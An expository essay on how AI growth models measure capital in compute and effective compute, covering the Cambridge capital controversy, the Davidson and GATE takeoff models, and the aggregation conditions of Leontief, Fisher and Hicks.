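# Compute and Effective Compute as Physical Measures of Capital in AI Growth Models

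## What a physical measure of capital is meant to solve

Growth economists study why an economy's output rises over time, using models that relate output to the inputs firms use. One of those inputs is capital, meaning the machines, buildings, vehicles and other produced goods that people use to make further goods. Economists normally measure capital in money. But some economists and AI researchers who study how artificial intelligence might affect growth now measure one part of it, the chips in data centres, by the number of arithmetic operations the chips can perform. This computing resource is usually called "compute", and some of these researchers adjust the number upward as software improves. A physical unit of this kind seems to avoid an objection to money measures that economists have argued over since the 1950s.

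### Why a growth model needs a quantity of capital

A production function is a formula for calculating output from the quantities of inputs. Swan (1956), in *Economic Growth and Capital Accumulation*, used a standard one, Y = K^α × N^β, where Y is annual output, K is the stock of capital, N is the labour force, and α and β add up to 1. In one of Swan's illustrations α is 0.4, so 10% more capital with the same labour force gives just under 4% more output.

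The formula also serves as a theory of incomes. The marginal product of an input is the extra output that one more unit of it brings. Under perfect competition, firms buy an input until its marginal product falls to its price, so Swan could derive the wage and the rate of profit from the production function. The wage is βY/N. The rate of profit, which is a year's profit as a share of the capital that earned it, is αY/K. In simple models like this one, it equals the rate of interest. Deriving incomes this way requires K to be a number.

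Economists measure labour in hours. This measure is rough, since workers differ, but it doesn't depend on prices. Capital has no obvious equivalent. An economy's capital includes lorries, blast furnaces, office blocks and looms, and counting them individually produces a long list, while the formula takes a single figure. Economists usually get that figure by adding up what the items are worth.

### How the interest rate gets into the total

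A machine's value depends on what it will earn and on how heavily buyers discount later earnings. A machine might earn 100 a year for ten years and then fall apart. At an interest rate of 5%, the payment due in a year is worth 95 today, because 95 in the bank would grow to about 100 by then. The payment due in ten years is worth only 61, and all ten together are worth about 772. At 10%, the last payment is worth 39 and the whole machine about 614. The higher interest rate therefore reduces the measured quantity of capital by a fifth, even though the machine and its earnings have not changed.

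A statistician cannot correct for this by scaling every value by the same factor, because the interest rate also changes the relative values of different machines. Suppose a second machine also earns 100 a year but lasts only two years. It is worth about 186 at 5% and 174 at 10%, a much smaller drop than the first machine's. The long-lived machine therefore counts as 4.2 of the short-lived ones at 5% but 3.5 at 10%.

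Joan Robinson, an economist at the University of Cambridge, raised the problem of measuring capital in a 1953–54 article on the production function. She complained that economics teachers had students write output as a function of labour and capital, then moved on before anyone could ask what unit capital was measured in. The problem is worst when the production function is used to explain the rate of profit from the quantity of capital, because measuring that quantity in money already requires the rate of profit. In *Search for a Will-O’-The-Wisp*, a chapter from a history of the dispute that first appeared in 1972, Harcourt (2022) wrote that a satisfactory unit would have to be independent of prices and of the division of income between wages and profits, and that the marginal product of capital in that unit would have to equal capital's reward. Harcourt noted that Nicholas Kaldor, another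 of the Cambridge critics, had reached the same objection independently.

Defenders of the production function answered that the argument confused mutual dependence with circular reasoning. Simultaneous equations can have a solution even though each unknown depends on the others. Swan made this point about the Swedish economist Knut Wicksell, who had worried about the same circularity decades earlier. It is a good answer to anyone who thinks that prices and profits cannot be determined together. Harcourt thought it missed the point of the critics, who were asking whether anyone could draw the production function at all. Plotting output against capital requires a quantity of capital, and if that quantity changes with the interest rate while the machines stay the same, the curve does not describe technology.

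Swan argued that a dollar's worth of capital at current prices is a good unit for very small changes around one equilibrium. He conceded that it is not a good unit for comparing two economies with quite different wages and interest rates, because a dollar's worth means something different in each. Comparisons on that scale need either a natural technical unit or an index number that approximates one. This matters for models of AI-driven growth, which make comparisons on a very large scale. In *Whatever Happened to the Cambridge Capital Theory Controversies?*, Cohen and Harcourt (2003) described the issues beneath the wider dispute as still unresolved.

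### Two earlier units

Robinson's own proposal was to measure equipment by the labour time that went into making it. Labour spent long before the equipment is ready ties up a firm's funds for longer, so Robinson added compound interest over the construction period. In Harcourt's notation the formula is

K_L = L_g × (1 + r)^t

where K_L is capital in units of labour time, L_g is the labour needed to build the equipment, r is the rate of profit and t is the number of periods between doing the work and having the equipment.

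Harcourt illustrated the problem with figures from the economist David Champernowne. One kind of equipment takes 20 units of labour and is ready at once. Another takes 40.2 units and is ready four periods after the labour is applied.

| Rate of profit | Quick-built equipment (labour units) | Slow-built equipment (labour units) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 20 | 40.2 | 2.0 |
| 5% | 20 | 48.9 | 2.4 |
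| 10% | 20 | 58.9 | 2.9 |

The unit is no longer money, but the measure still depends on the interest rate, and the relative size of the two kinds of equipment still changes with that rate. Robinson did not claim otherwise. She meant the measure to reflect what equipment costs a business in a capitalist economy, which includes interest.

Swan imagined capital for which the difficulty could not arise. In an appendix to the 1956 paper, all capital consists of identical sets of Meccano, a construction toy made of metal strips, bolts and wheels. The sets never wear out, and their owners can rebuild them as any kind of machine, instantly and at almost no cost, including machines invented after the sets were made. The quantity of capital is then the number of sets, whatever the rate of interest. Swan called this a scarecrow to keep off Robinson and the index-number critics, and did not claim that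 real capital was like it.

Even when capital can be measured in a physical unit, such as Meccano sets, the quantity of capital does not by itself determine the rate of profit. Suppose one more set raises output by 10 bushels of wheat a year. Its owner earns 10% if a set costs 100 bushels, but only 5% if it costs 200. The production function gives the 10 bushels, but the rate of profit also depends on the price of a set, as Swan pointed out. In his scarecrow economy, Swan assumed that this price never changes.

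### Counting operations

AI hardware seems easier to measure in a common physical unit than looms or lorries are. Training or running a modern AI system consists very largely of multiplying and adding numbers, and one can count these operations.

The unit is the floating-point operation, or FLOP, which is one piece of arithmetic on floating-point numbers. These numbers are a computer's version of scientific notation, with some digits and an exponent that sets where the point goes. The count is partly a matter of convention. In a teaching slide on Netlib, a long-standing library of numerical software, an addition or a multiplication counts as 1 FLOP, a division or a square root as 4, and a logarithm as 8. So even this unit adds unlike things together using weights, though the weights don't depend on prices or interest.

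FLOP/s measures how many floating-point operations hardware can perform per second. *GATE* (Epoch AI, 2025), a model that links investment in compute to automation and economic growth, uses Nvidia's H100 AI chip as its benchmark. An H100 can perform about 10¹⁵ operations per second. A year has about 30 million seconds, so its capacity is roughly 3 × 10²² FLOP per year.

FLOP/s (or FLOP per year) measures a stock of capital, while FLOP measures the service that stock provides. A power station has a capacity in megawatts whether or not it is running, but it supplies megawatt-hours only when it runs. Similarly, an H100 that sits idle for half the year still has a capacity of 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, but it performs at most 1.6 × 10²² operations that year. Although FLOP/s is a rate, it measures a stock because it describes the capacity a chip has at a given moment.

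National statisticians make the same distinction for other assets. The OECD's *Measuring Capital* (2009), a manual for compiling official figures, separates the productive stock of an asset from the flow of capital services, and assumes that the flow is proportional to the stock. This gives a usable physical measure for lorries of one type. To add lorries to other kinds of asset, statisticians weight each kind by its user cost, as the OECD explained in 2019. User cost is roughly the cost of using an asset for a year, including interest.

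Writers on AI often confuse computing capacity, which is a rate, with the amount of computation used, which is a quantity. A footnote in Epoch AI's *GATE* expands "FLOP" as operations per second, but elsewhere *GATE* measures the stock of compute in FLOP per year and training runs in FLOP. In *We Won’t be Missed*, a growth model of an economy in which computers can do all valuable work, Restrepo (2025) calls compute a stock and defines it as the number of computations the economy can perform per unit of time. This is consistent, but a reader would be wrong to take "stock" to mean an accumulated number of operations. The abbreviation "FLOPs" adds to the confusion because some people use it for the quantity and others for the rate. A forum post, *Avoid the abbreviation “FLOPs”*, proposes replacing it with FLOP and FLOP/s. The discussion below the post includes an example in which someone had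 set the computing power of the human brain, a rate, beside the computation used to train the language model GPT-3, a quantity. Another commenter calculated that the figures, taken at face value, implied that the training used about as many operations as a brain performs in 100 days.

Other terms classify operations by their purpose. Training compute is the operations used to create or improve a model. Epoch AI treats it as a fixed cost because developers can copy a trained model any number of times without retraining it. Inference compute is the operations used to run a trained model, and each use requires more. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) also separates out experimental compute, the operations researchers use to run trials while looking for better methods.

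Effective compute is physical compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency, which Cunningham and colleagues define as the inverse of the training compute needed to reach a given level of capability. If a new method reaches that level with half the compute, algorithmic efficiency doubles, and so does the effective compute of a data centre with the same chips.

A growth model can use these quantities where older models used a money total. In Restrepo's model, once computers do all the work that growth depends on, each additional unit of computing capacity adds the same amount of output. Restrepo puts the world's present capacity at about 10²¹ FLOP/s, a figure that can be interpreted without an interest rate.

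To do the job that critics said a money total could not do, such a number must meet two conditions. First, its unit must stay fixed when prices change. This holds for a given collection of chips. An H100 rated at 10¹⁵ FLOP/s has that rating whether the interest rate is 5% or 10%, although the rate may influence which chips firms build or buy. Second, one unit must do the same work wherever it is used, on an old chip or a new one, in training or in inference. Many units meet only the first condition. Machinery weighs the same at every interest rate, for example, but a tonne of lorries and a tonne of looms do different things. Swan's Meccano sets met both conditions, but only because Swan assumed that they were identical and that anyone could turn them into anything.

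## How growth models turn spending into a stock of compute

In Swan's Meccano economy, the price of a set never changed, so a given sum always bought the same quantity of capital. But a dollar spent on AI chips buys more operations almost every year. A model that measures AI capital in operations therefore needs rules for converting spending into capacity, removing old chips from the total, and accounting for better algorithms.

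### Davidson's three factors

Davidson (2023), in *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, asked how quickly AI might go from being able to do 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020, to being able to do all of them. Davidson worked at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, and answered with an economic simulation. The simulation needed a single quantity that spending and research could increase, and that would determine what AI could do. Davidson used effective compute:

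effective compute in the largest training run = software × FLOP per dollar × dollars spent

The software term is algorithmic efficiency, with the algorithms of 2020 set at 1. The formula multiplies its terms, so a tenfold improvement in algorithms has the same effect as a tenfold improvement in chips or a tenfold increase in the budget.

Davidson counted every kind of algorithmic progress as extra compute. This strong assumption implies that researchers with the ideas of 2020, a few years to experiment, and some enormous amount of compute could have trained AI to do all cognitive tasks. Under this assumption, better algorithms only reduce the amount of compute required. The formula has no separate term for a discovery that makes something possible for the first time.

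Davidson's best guess was that, with 2020 algorithms, training AI able to do all cognitive tasks would take about 10³⁶ FLOP, and training AI able to do 20% of them would take about 10³². That gap is four orders of magnitude, or a factor of 10,000, though Davidson thought anything from one to eight orders was plausible. The evidence was indirect. Training the language model GPT-3 took about 300 times as much compute as training GPT-2, and Davidson guessed that two improvements of that size might be enough to cross the gap, which would make it about five orders of magnitude. Comparing brain sizes and abilities among humans and other animals suggested a gap of about two orders.

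The time to cross the gap depends on how fast the three factors grow. In a simple version, where people do all the research, effective compute in the largest training run grows by about half an order of magnitude a year, so crossing takes eight years. Davidson's Full Takeoff Model adds a feedback loop. As AI improves, it does more of the chip and algorithm design and raises world output, which pays for more chips. Crossing takes about five years with Davidson's best-guess inputs, and the median across 10,000 simulations with varied inputs is about three years.

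Davidson's formula gives the FLOP that one training run uses up, rather than a stock of capacity. The full model distinguishes the accumulated stock of AI chips from each year's production, but Davidson's summary mentions this only in a footnote.

Researchers still use this kind of multiplication. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) estimates that effective compute grows about tenfold a year by multiplying growth in compute per dollar (about 1.5 times a year), hardware spending (about 2.5 times) and algorithmic efficiency. Those figures imply that algorithmic efficiency grows about 2.7 times a year. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) uses a shorter product, L = C × A, where C is the compute devoted to AI improving itself, A is the AI's computational efficiency and L is the resulting quantity of AI labour. Growth in A means more labour of the same quality, so the paper calls the result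 a labour explosion rather than an intelligence explosion.

### How GATE builds up its stock

The research group Epoch AI, which built *GATE*, had earlier coded Davidson's model and run its simulations, according to Epoch AI's *An Interactive Model of AI Takeoff Speeds*. GATE keeps the multiplication from Davidson's model but applies it to a stock of chips that accumulates and wears out.

Hardware efficiency, H, is the capacity a dollar buys, in FLOP per year per dollar. *GATE* starts H at 10¹⁸, based on an H100 price of roughly $30,000. Software efficiency, S, is algorithmic efficiency relative to the model's starting year, so it starts at 1. A dollar therefore buys H × S units of effective compute.

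Both efficiencies grow through research. The equation for hardware is

growth rate of H = θ × H^(−φ) × R^λ

where R is annual spending on hardware research and θ, φ and λ are constants. Software has an equation of the same form with its own constants. At the default settings, H initially grows by 27.5% a year and S by 70%. Doubling the research budget raises either growth rate by only about a tenth. Progress also gets harder as it accumulates. For a given budget, each doubling of H lowers its growth rate by about 5%, and each doubling of S lowers its growth rate by about 20%. Both efficiencies also have ceilings, which by default are 10²³ for H and 10,000 for S, and growth slows as they get closer.

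The physical stock of compute, Q, measured in FLOP per year, follows the same kind of rule that economists use for other capital:

yearly change in Q = I × H − δ × Q

I is the year's spending on chips at list price. Multiplying it by H gives the new capacity. The last term removes a share δ of the old capacity. GATE sets δ at 30% a year, based on how often chips failed in one supercomputer.

In *GATE*, buying chips quickly costs more than list price because chip factories take about two years to build and depend on specialised suppliers. At the default settings, the world pays about a third more than list price if it adds chips equal to a tenth of the existing stock in a year, and ten times list price if it adds as many chips as already exist. GATE also caps usable compute at 2 × 10³⁸ FLOP per year because computers give off heat, but this limit is so far above present capacity that it can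 be left out of the equations at first.

In these symbols, effective compute, C, is

C = Q × S

C can therefore change because Q changes or because S changes, and adding the two effects gives *GATE*'s rule for effective compute:

yearly change in C = C × (growth rate of S) − δ × C + I × H × S

The growth rate of S multiplies all of C in the first term, so better software raises the effective capacity of every installed chip. H appears only in the last term, next to this year's spending, so better hardware affects only the chips that firms are now buying.

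The difference is easier to see if one writes the stock as a sum of past purchases. In yearly steps, with 30% of the chips lost each year,

C(t) = S(t) × [I(t)H(t) + 0.7 × I(t−1)H(t−1) + 0.7² × I(t−2)H(t−2) + …]

Each year's spending counts at that year's hardware efficiency, and today's software efficiency multiplies the total. This assumes that a new algorithm helps a five-year-old chip as much as a new chip.

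If firms spend the same amount on chips every year and the stock has settled at a constant level, a sudden doubling of S doubles effective compute immediately, but a sudden doubling of H has no effect at first because the installed chips are the same. The stock then grows as firms replace old chips with better ones. With GATE's depreciation rate, it is about 26% larger after one year and 78% larger after five, and it takes about ten years to come within a few per cent of doubling.

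### A billion dollars of chips, one year on

An example with round numbers shows how far effective compute can diverge from spending. It leaves out the extra cost of buying quickly and the buildings, cooling and networking that a data centre needs.

A firm spends $1 billion on chips at 10¹⁸ FLOP per year per dollar. This buys 10²⁷ FLOP per year, the capacity of about 33,000 H100s. Over the next year the firm loses 30% of that capacity. It then spends another $1 billion, when a dollar buys 1.4 times as much capacity as before. Meanwhile, algorithmic efficiency has tripled.

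| | Physical compute (10²⁷ FLOP per year) | Software efficiency | Effective compute (10²⁷ per year) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First purchase, when new | 1.0 | 1 | 1.0 |
| First purchase, a year later | 0.7 | 3 | 2.1 |
| Second purchase | 1.4 | 3 | 4.2 |
| Total after the second purchase | 2.1 | 3 | 6.3 |

The firm's cumulative spending has doubled, while its effective compute has risen 6.3-fold. Without technical progress, the firm would have 1.7 times its original capacity. Better hardware raises this to 2.1 times, and better software triples that to 6.3. Software alone would have raised effective compute 2.1-fold even if the firm had made no second purchase, without replacing the chips that failed.

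Software progress would raise effective compute more than equally fast hardware progress. If only software efficiency tripled, the firm would end the year with 5.1 times its original effective compute. If only hardware efficiency tripled, it would have 3.7 times, because the surviving chips from the first purchase would not improve.

The result depends heavily on the rate of software progress, and estimates of that rate differ a lot. With *GATE*'s initial growth rates for hardware and software, effective compute in the example would rise only about 3.4-fold. GATE's software rate draws on studies in which the compute needed for a given level of performance halved every 8 to 16 months. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) uses a more recent estimate that software improvements alone double the efficiency of training compute about every 4.5 months. At that pace,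 software efficiency rises more than sixfold in a year, and the firm would end up with about 13 times its original effective compute from the same chips and spending.

### From compute to output

*GATE* divides effective compute between training and inference, which affect output in different ways.

Training determines which tasks AI can do. Each year's training compute adds to a running total, which represents the size of the largest training run. This total does not depreciate, because a trained model does not wear out. Each year's compute is counted at that year's software efficiency, so later software improvements do not increase the amount already in the total.

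The share of tasks that AI can automate, f, depends on the logarithm of training compute, C_T. *GATE* starts with 10% of tasks automated, and the share begins to rise once training compute passes about 10³⁰·⁵ effective FLOP. All tasks become automatable at 10³⁶·⁵, a figure based on a 2020 estimate by the researcher Ajeya Cotra that drew partly on comparisons with the human brain. Between those two points, the formula with the default settings is approximately

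f = 0.1 + 0.9 × (log₁₀ C_T − 30.5) / 6

Each tenfold increase in training compute therefore automates another 15% of tasks. At 10³³·⁵, halfway along the range on a logarithmic scale, AI can do 55% of tasks. In GATE, extra inference compute can also make up for part of a shortfall in training compute.

At GATE's starting price, enough chips to perform 10³⁶·⁵ operations in a year would cost about $3 × 10¹⁸, or almost 30,000 times the world's annual output. If H and S both reached their default ceilings, the same effective compute would cost about $3 billion. No feasible increase in spending could therefore produce full automation in GATE without large gains in efficiency.

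Inference compute determines how much work AI does on the tasks it can perform. *GATE* expresses this work in "digital workers", meaning the number of people who would be needed to do the same amount of a task. The number of digital workers on a task is

N = inference compute allocated to the task / inference compute that one worker's output requires

Both quantities are measured in effective FLOP per year. The requirement ranges from 10¹⁵ for the easiest task, based loosely on early software for recognising printed characters, to 10²⁴ for the hardest, based on an estimate of the computing power of the human brain. If the firm in the example used all its chips on the hardest tasks, and training had advanced far enough for AI to do them, its first purchase would supply 1,000 digital workers, and a year later it would have 6,300.

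Compute has very different returns in inference and training. Doubling the inference compute on a task doubles the number of digital workers doing it, whereas doubling training compute adds only about 4.5 percentage points to the share of tasks that AI can do.

*GATE* then combines these tasks with other inputs in a production function:

Y = A × T^(1−α−μ) × K^α × F^μ

Y is world output and T is the combined input of all labour tasks, whether people or AI perform them. K is ordinary capital, F is a fixed input such as land, and A is general productivity, which stays constant. By default α is 0.35 and μ is 0, so F has no effect on output and T has an exponent of 0.65.

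Human and digital workers can replace each other fully on any task that AI can do, so the input to that task is L + N, the sum of the two. On other tasks it is just L. To get T, GATE combines the tasks with the formula

T = (average of (task input)^ρ)^(1/ρ)

where ρ is −0.65. A negative ρ means that a large quantity of one task makes up poorly for a shortage of another, so the tasks that only people can do limit total output.

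Suppose AI goes from doing none of the tasks to doing half of them, and the supply of digital workers is unlimited. By default, GATE lets human workers move freely to the other half, where each task then has twice as many people as before. The combined labour input rises about 5.8-fold, and output rises about 3.1-fold if ordinary capital stays the same. More inference compute would not raise output further, because the tasks AI can do already have unlimited labour. Further growth would need more ordinary capital, more people or enough training compute to automate more tasks.

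Once AI can do every task, this limit disappears, and doubling both compute and ordinary capital roughly doubles output. In the Full Takeoff Model, by contrast, machines and equipment do some tasks that neither people nor AI can do. Davidson's "wild guess" was that unlimited AI workers with no additional machinery would raise output only about sixfold. GATE has no such maximum because its production function lets extra labour make up for any shortage of capital, although it takes more and more labour to do so.

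Although chips are capital, they enter *GATE*'s production function through the labour term. Epoch AI describes this "labour accumulation" as a metaphor and says that compute accumulates much like ordinary capital. The capital term, K, is still a money total and starts at $450 trillion, Epoch AI's estimate of the value of the world's physical capital. *GATE* therefore measures compute in operations and the rest of capital in money, the unit Robinson objected to.

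Output also pays for the next round of chips and research. Davidson assumed that this investment speeds up once AI can do about 6% of tasks, and set its later growth rates by judgement. In GATE, an imaginary planner who knows the model's equations divides output between consumption, chips, research and ordinary capital to make people as well off as possible over time.

With the default settings, the planner in *GATE* immediately invests 20% of world output, or nearly $20 trillion a year, in AI. Epoch AI calls this unrealistic. During the period of automation, GATE's growth rates are 2 to 20 times the recent average of about 3% a year. In its documentation, Epoch AI describes such results as conditional forecasts that are more useful for showing how the parts of the model interact than for their numbers. Epoch AI's *impact report 2025* lists calibrating the model with real-world data as further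 work.

### A stock of AI capital in dollars

Economists can also measure AI capital in money while correcting for better chips. *AI-Augmented Capital-Skill Complementarity* (Luduvice and Pinheiro, 2026), a Federal Reserve Bank of Cleveland working paper, does this in constant 2019 dollars. Its model divides capital into structures, equipment and AI.

They first estimated how quickly the price of a chip of constant quality had fallen. They used a hedonic regression, which relates a product's price to its characteristics, in this case a chip's maximum operations per second, memory and maximum power draw. A separate term for each year captured how much cheaper a chip with given characteristics had become. On this measure, prices fell by 97% between 2013 and 2024, or about 27% a year. Each year, a dollar therefore bought about 1.37 times as much quality-adjusted hardware as the year before,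 a somewhat faster improvement than GATE's initial rate of hardware progress.

Luduvice and Pinheiro then divided each year's AI investment by this price index and added up the results:

this year's AI capital = (1 − 0.156) × last year's AI capital + this year's investment in 2019 dollars

By this method, the stock grew from $15 billion in 2018 to $625 billion in 2024. The investment figures come from Stanford University's 2025 AI Index Report, which uses a database of money going into AI companies, including through acquisitions and share offerings. This covers much more than chips, since a company can spend its funding on salaries, and an acquisition may only change who owns existing assets. The method still uses the price of chips to convert all the money into a quantity of capital.

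The calculation has nearly the same form as GATE's rule for physical compute. In the example of the two purchases, a dollar buys 1.4 times as much capacity in the second year, so the second $1 billion counts as $1.4 billion at first-year prices. Adding the $0.7 billion that survives from the first purchase gives $2.1 billion. This matches the 2.1 × 10²⁷ FLOP per year in the table, because a first-year dollar buys 10¹⁸ FLOP per year. A dollar total corrected this way is physical compute in another unit, provided that the price index tracks only the price of a FLOP/s. Luduvice and Pinheiro's index also accounts for memory and power draw. Their depreciation rate, 15.6%, is about half of GATE's and would raise the total in the example to $2.2 billion.

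AI capital has a much smaller role in Luduvice and Pinheiro's production function than compute has in GATE. It is paired with a combination of highly skilled labour and equipment, and its estimated weight is only about 2.4%. The estimated elasticity of substitution between the two is 0.89, which means that when the relative price of AI capital falls by 1%, firms use about 0.89% more of it relative to the combination. Because the elasticity is below 1, the two are complements. Halving the price of AI capital permanently raises output by about 1%. These estimates are only indirect evidence about AI chips, because the chip series was too short for the estimation and Luduvice and Pinheiro used official data on computers and peripherals instead.

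The two approaches differ most in how they treat software. Luduvice and Pinheiro include a term for technical progress that lowers the price of AI capital, as H does in GATE, but no equivalent of S. If a new algorithm tripled the useful work of every installed chip, effective compute in GATE would triple. Luduvice and Pinheiro's stock, measured in 2019 dollars, would stay the same, and the improvement would have to appear elsewhere in their model, for example as higher general productivity.

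## When different machines can be added into one quantity

Both GATE and the dollar series of Luduvice and Pinheiro combine chips of many ages into one number by weighting each chip and adding up the results. Any weights will produce a total, but it can stand in for the chips in a production function only under certain conditions, most of which economists worked out between the 1930s and the 1960s. The main conditions concern how machines work alongside other inputs, such as labour or electricity, and they apply whether the weights come from prices or from engineering data.

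### Leontief's condition

Suppose that output depends on two kinds of machine and on labour:

Y = f(K₁, K₂, L)

An economist who wants a single quantity of capital needs an index, J, that depends only on the two kinds of machine and can replace them in the formula:

Y = F(J(K₁, K₂), L)

A capital aggregate is an index that combines different machines into one quantity. Wassily Leontief's *Introduction to a Theory of the Internal Structure of Functional Relationships* (1947) gives the condition for one to exist. The marginal rate of substitution between two kinds of machine is the number of machines of one kind that can replace one machine of the other without changing output. A capital aggregate exists if and only if this rate does not depend on labour or any other input outside the index.

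If output depends on the machines only through the index J, then two collections of machines with the same J produce the same output with any number of workers. So if replacing some machines with others leaves output unchanged with ten workers, it must also do so with a thousand. Conversely, if the rate at which one type of machine can replace another without changing output is the same at every level of labour, then the sets of equally productive collections are also the same, and numbering those sets from least to most productive gives the index.

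The condition can fail for a delivery firm that has ten lorries carrying 10 tonnes each and ten vans carrying 2 tonnes each, with one driver needed per vehicle. With 30 drivers, another lorry adds 10 tonnes of capacity and another van adds 2, so a lorry is worth five vans and the fleet amounts to 60 vans. With only 15 drivers, the firm uses all its lorries and five of its vans, and carries 110 tonnes. Another lorry would then add 8 tonnes, because it would take a driver from a van, and another van would add nothing. Sixty actual vans with 15 drivers would carry only 30 tonnes.

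Leontief's condition allows an index that is not a sum. If Y = K₁^0.2 × K₂^0.2 × L^0.6, the marginal rate of substitution between the two kinds of machine depends on how many there are of each, but not on labour. The index is J = (K₁ × K₂)^0.5, and doubling one kind of machine alone raises it by 41%. A total in FLOP per year is more restrictive because it adds chips at fixed weights, which requires one chip to replace the same number of another kind however many of each a firm has.

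### Fisher's theorem

Leontief's result concerns a single production function, but an economy has many firms with different machines, and workers can move between firms. Franklin Fisher, an economist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, analyzed this case in 1965. In his model, each firm's technology is part of its machines, which cannot move to another firm, while workers go wherever they add most to total output. Returns to scale are constant, so doubling both machines and workers doubles output.

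Fisher (1981), in *On the Simultaneous Existence of Full and Partial Capital Aggregates*, summarised the result for the case where each firm has one kind of capital. An aggregate exists if, and only if, a unit of one kind of capital is equivalent to a fixed number of units of another. If v labels the kind of machine, such as its year of manufacture, the condition is

F_v(K_v, L_v) = F(b_v × K_v, L_v)

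F is the same function for every kind of machine, and b_v is the fixed number for machines of kind v. Economists call this a capital-augmenting difference. The aggregate is then a weighted sum:

J = b₁K₁ + b₂K₂ + b₃K₃ + …

In the delivery firm, the difference between lorries and vans would be capital-augmenting if a lorry carried as much as five vans and also needed five drivers. A lorry that needs only one driver carries the same load with less labour, so no single value of b can describe both its load and the number of drivers it needs.

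A numerical example shows why the sum works when the condition holds. Suppose output is the square root of the product of capital and labour. There are 100 old machines with b = 1, 100 new ones with b = 3, and 100 workers, so J is 400. Output is highest when every worker has the same amount of weighted capital, because moving a worker from one type of machine to the other would then not raise output. That puts 25 workers on the old machines and 75 on the new ones. The old machines produce √(100 × 25) = 50 and the new ones √(300 × 75) = 150, for a total of 200, which is what the formula gives for 400 units of capital and 100 workers.

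Machines that differ by more than a fixed multiplier cannot be added into one quantity, because the ratio of their surpluses (what each adds to output after its workers are paid) changes with the wage. For example, if carrying a tonne earns $100 a day and drivers cost nothing, a ten-tonne lorry has a surplus of $1,000 and a two-tonne van has $200, a ratio of five to one. If each vehicle needs one driver at $100 a day, the surpluses are $900 and $100, and the ratio is nine to one. The wage depends on how plentiful labour is, so the marginal rate of substitution between the machines changes with the amount of labour, which breaks Leontief's condition. If the lorry needed five drivers, its surplus at the higher wage would be $500, still five times the van's. Under constant returns, a machine's surplus at every possible wage is enough to reconstruct its whole production function, so two machines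 whose surpluses always stay in the same ratio can differ only by a fixed multiplier.

### Chips as one part of the capital stock

A measure of compute covers chips but not the buildings, cooling and power equipment around them. Fisher called an index of only some kinds of capital a partial aggregate, and showed that it must meet a further condition. At a given wage, the amount of left-out capital a firm has must not affect how much an extra unit of the included capital adds to output. For compute, this means a chip must add as much to output in a badly cooled data centre with a slow network as in a good one.

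This condition is so strict that a single firm can violate it. In Fisher's example, a firm's output is a product of powers of plant, equipment and labour, similar to Swan's formula. If one such firm exists, neither plant nor equipment can be aggregated separately, whatever technology the other firms use, though an aggregate of the two together may still exist.

Fisher also gave an example in which a partial aggregate exists because one kind of capital does the same work as labour. If a machine always replaces three workers, it is worth three workers' wages, whatever other capital the firm has. The production function in *GATE* would have this form if there were only one task and AI could do it, since digital workers add to human ones. Treating compute as labour simplifies the model and also helps to justify a measure of compute that leaves out the rest of the capital stock. The justification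 weakens if chips need electricity or other inputs that the workers they replace do not.

Many AI developers rent chips, so chips can move between users, but this mobility only partly solves the problem of adding different kinds together. *Aggregate Production Functions* (Fisher, 1981) examines the case where firms can move all their machines. Identical machines then add up, wherever they are. For different kinds of machine, each firm must still have a valid index of its own. In addition, either all firms must use the same index, or they must all combine their own index with other inputs in the same way. Suppose one customer finds a new chip worth three old ones and another finds it worth five. Their indexes differ, so an aggregate is possible only if they combine chips with other inputs in the same way.

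### Hicks's condition on prices

In the 1930s, the British economist John Hicks found a different justification for adding unlike goods together. If the prices of several goods stay in the same proportion, economists can add the goods up by value and treat the total as a single good.

Suppose one kind of machine always costs $10,000 and another always costs $30,000. A firm with $600,000 to spend will choose the best mix for its purposes. The budget and the firm's other inputs determine that mix, so total spending can represent both machines in the production function. If the second machine's price falls to $20,000, the same budget buys a different range of mixes, and total spending no longer measures the same thing as before. Total spending also works as a measure only if firms can freely choose the mix, which they cannot do with machines they bought years ago and cannot exchange.

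Hicks's condition, that the relative prices of the goods being added stay constant, offers some support for keeping compute apart from other capital. At *GATE*'s initial rate of hardware progress, the price of computing capacity falls by about a fifth a year relative to other goods, so adding chips and office blocks by value would violate the condition from the start. Old and new chips meet the condition if their prices always stay in proportion to the operations they can perform. But buyers of second-hand chips also consider running costs, so that proportion may change with the price of electricity.

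### What C = Q × S assumes

Effective compute in GATE is the rated capacity of the surviving chips, Q, multiplied by software efficiency, S. In Fisher's notation, the weight on a chip is

b_v = operations per year for chip v × S

Different machines can be added into one quantity only if hardware and software differences are both capital-augmenting. A chip with three times the rated capacity must behave like three chips in every use and with every combination of other inputs. An algorithm that triples S must have the same effect as tripling the number of every kind of chip. Neither assumption is safe without evidence, because chips also differ in memory and energy use, and some algorithms help more at large scale than at small.

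Epoch AI describes effective compute in *GATE* as "quality adjusted" compute and argues that few other factors predict AI progress as well as effective compute does. Epoch AI also acknowledges that the measure leaves out the supply of data and the difference between parallel and sequential work. Either could change how many old chips a new chip is worth. For example, three slow chips can match one fast chip if they can share the work, but not if each step has to wait for the one before it.

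In a hypothetical case where the sum is exact, an old chip does one unit of work an hour and draws 1 kilowatt. A new chip does three units, draws 3 kilowatts, and needs three times as much memory, space and maintenance. A firm with 1,000 old chips and 500 new ones has the equivalent of 1,000 + 3 × 500 = 2,500 old chips. With 2,500 kilowatts of power it can do 2,500 units of work an hour, and with 1,250 kilowatts it can do 1,250. A firm with 2,500 old chips could do the same amount of work with either power supply.

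Suppose instead that the new chip draws only 1.5 kilowatts for its three units of work. When power is short, the first firm runs its new chips first. The two firms still have the same rated capacity, but they no longer do the same amount of work.

| Power available (kilowatts) | Work per hour with 1,000 old and 500 new chips | Work per hour with 2,500 old chips |
|---|---|---|
| 2,500 | 2,500 | 2,500 |
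| 1,750 | 2,500 | 1,750 |
| 1,250 | 2,000 | 1,250 |
| 750 | 1,500 | 750 |

With plenty of power, a new chip does as much work as three old ones. But with 1,250 kilowatts, a firm that has only old chips can do at most 1,250 units of work however many it owns, so no number of old chips could match the mixed stock. Changing the weight from three would not help, because any other weight would be wrong when power is plentiful.

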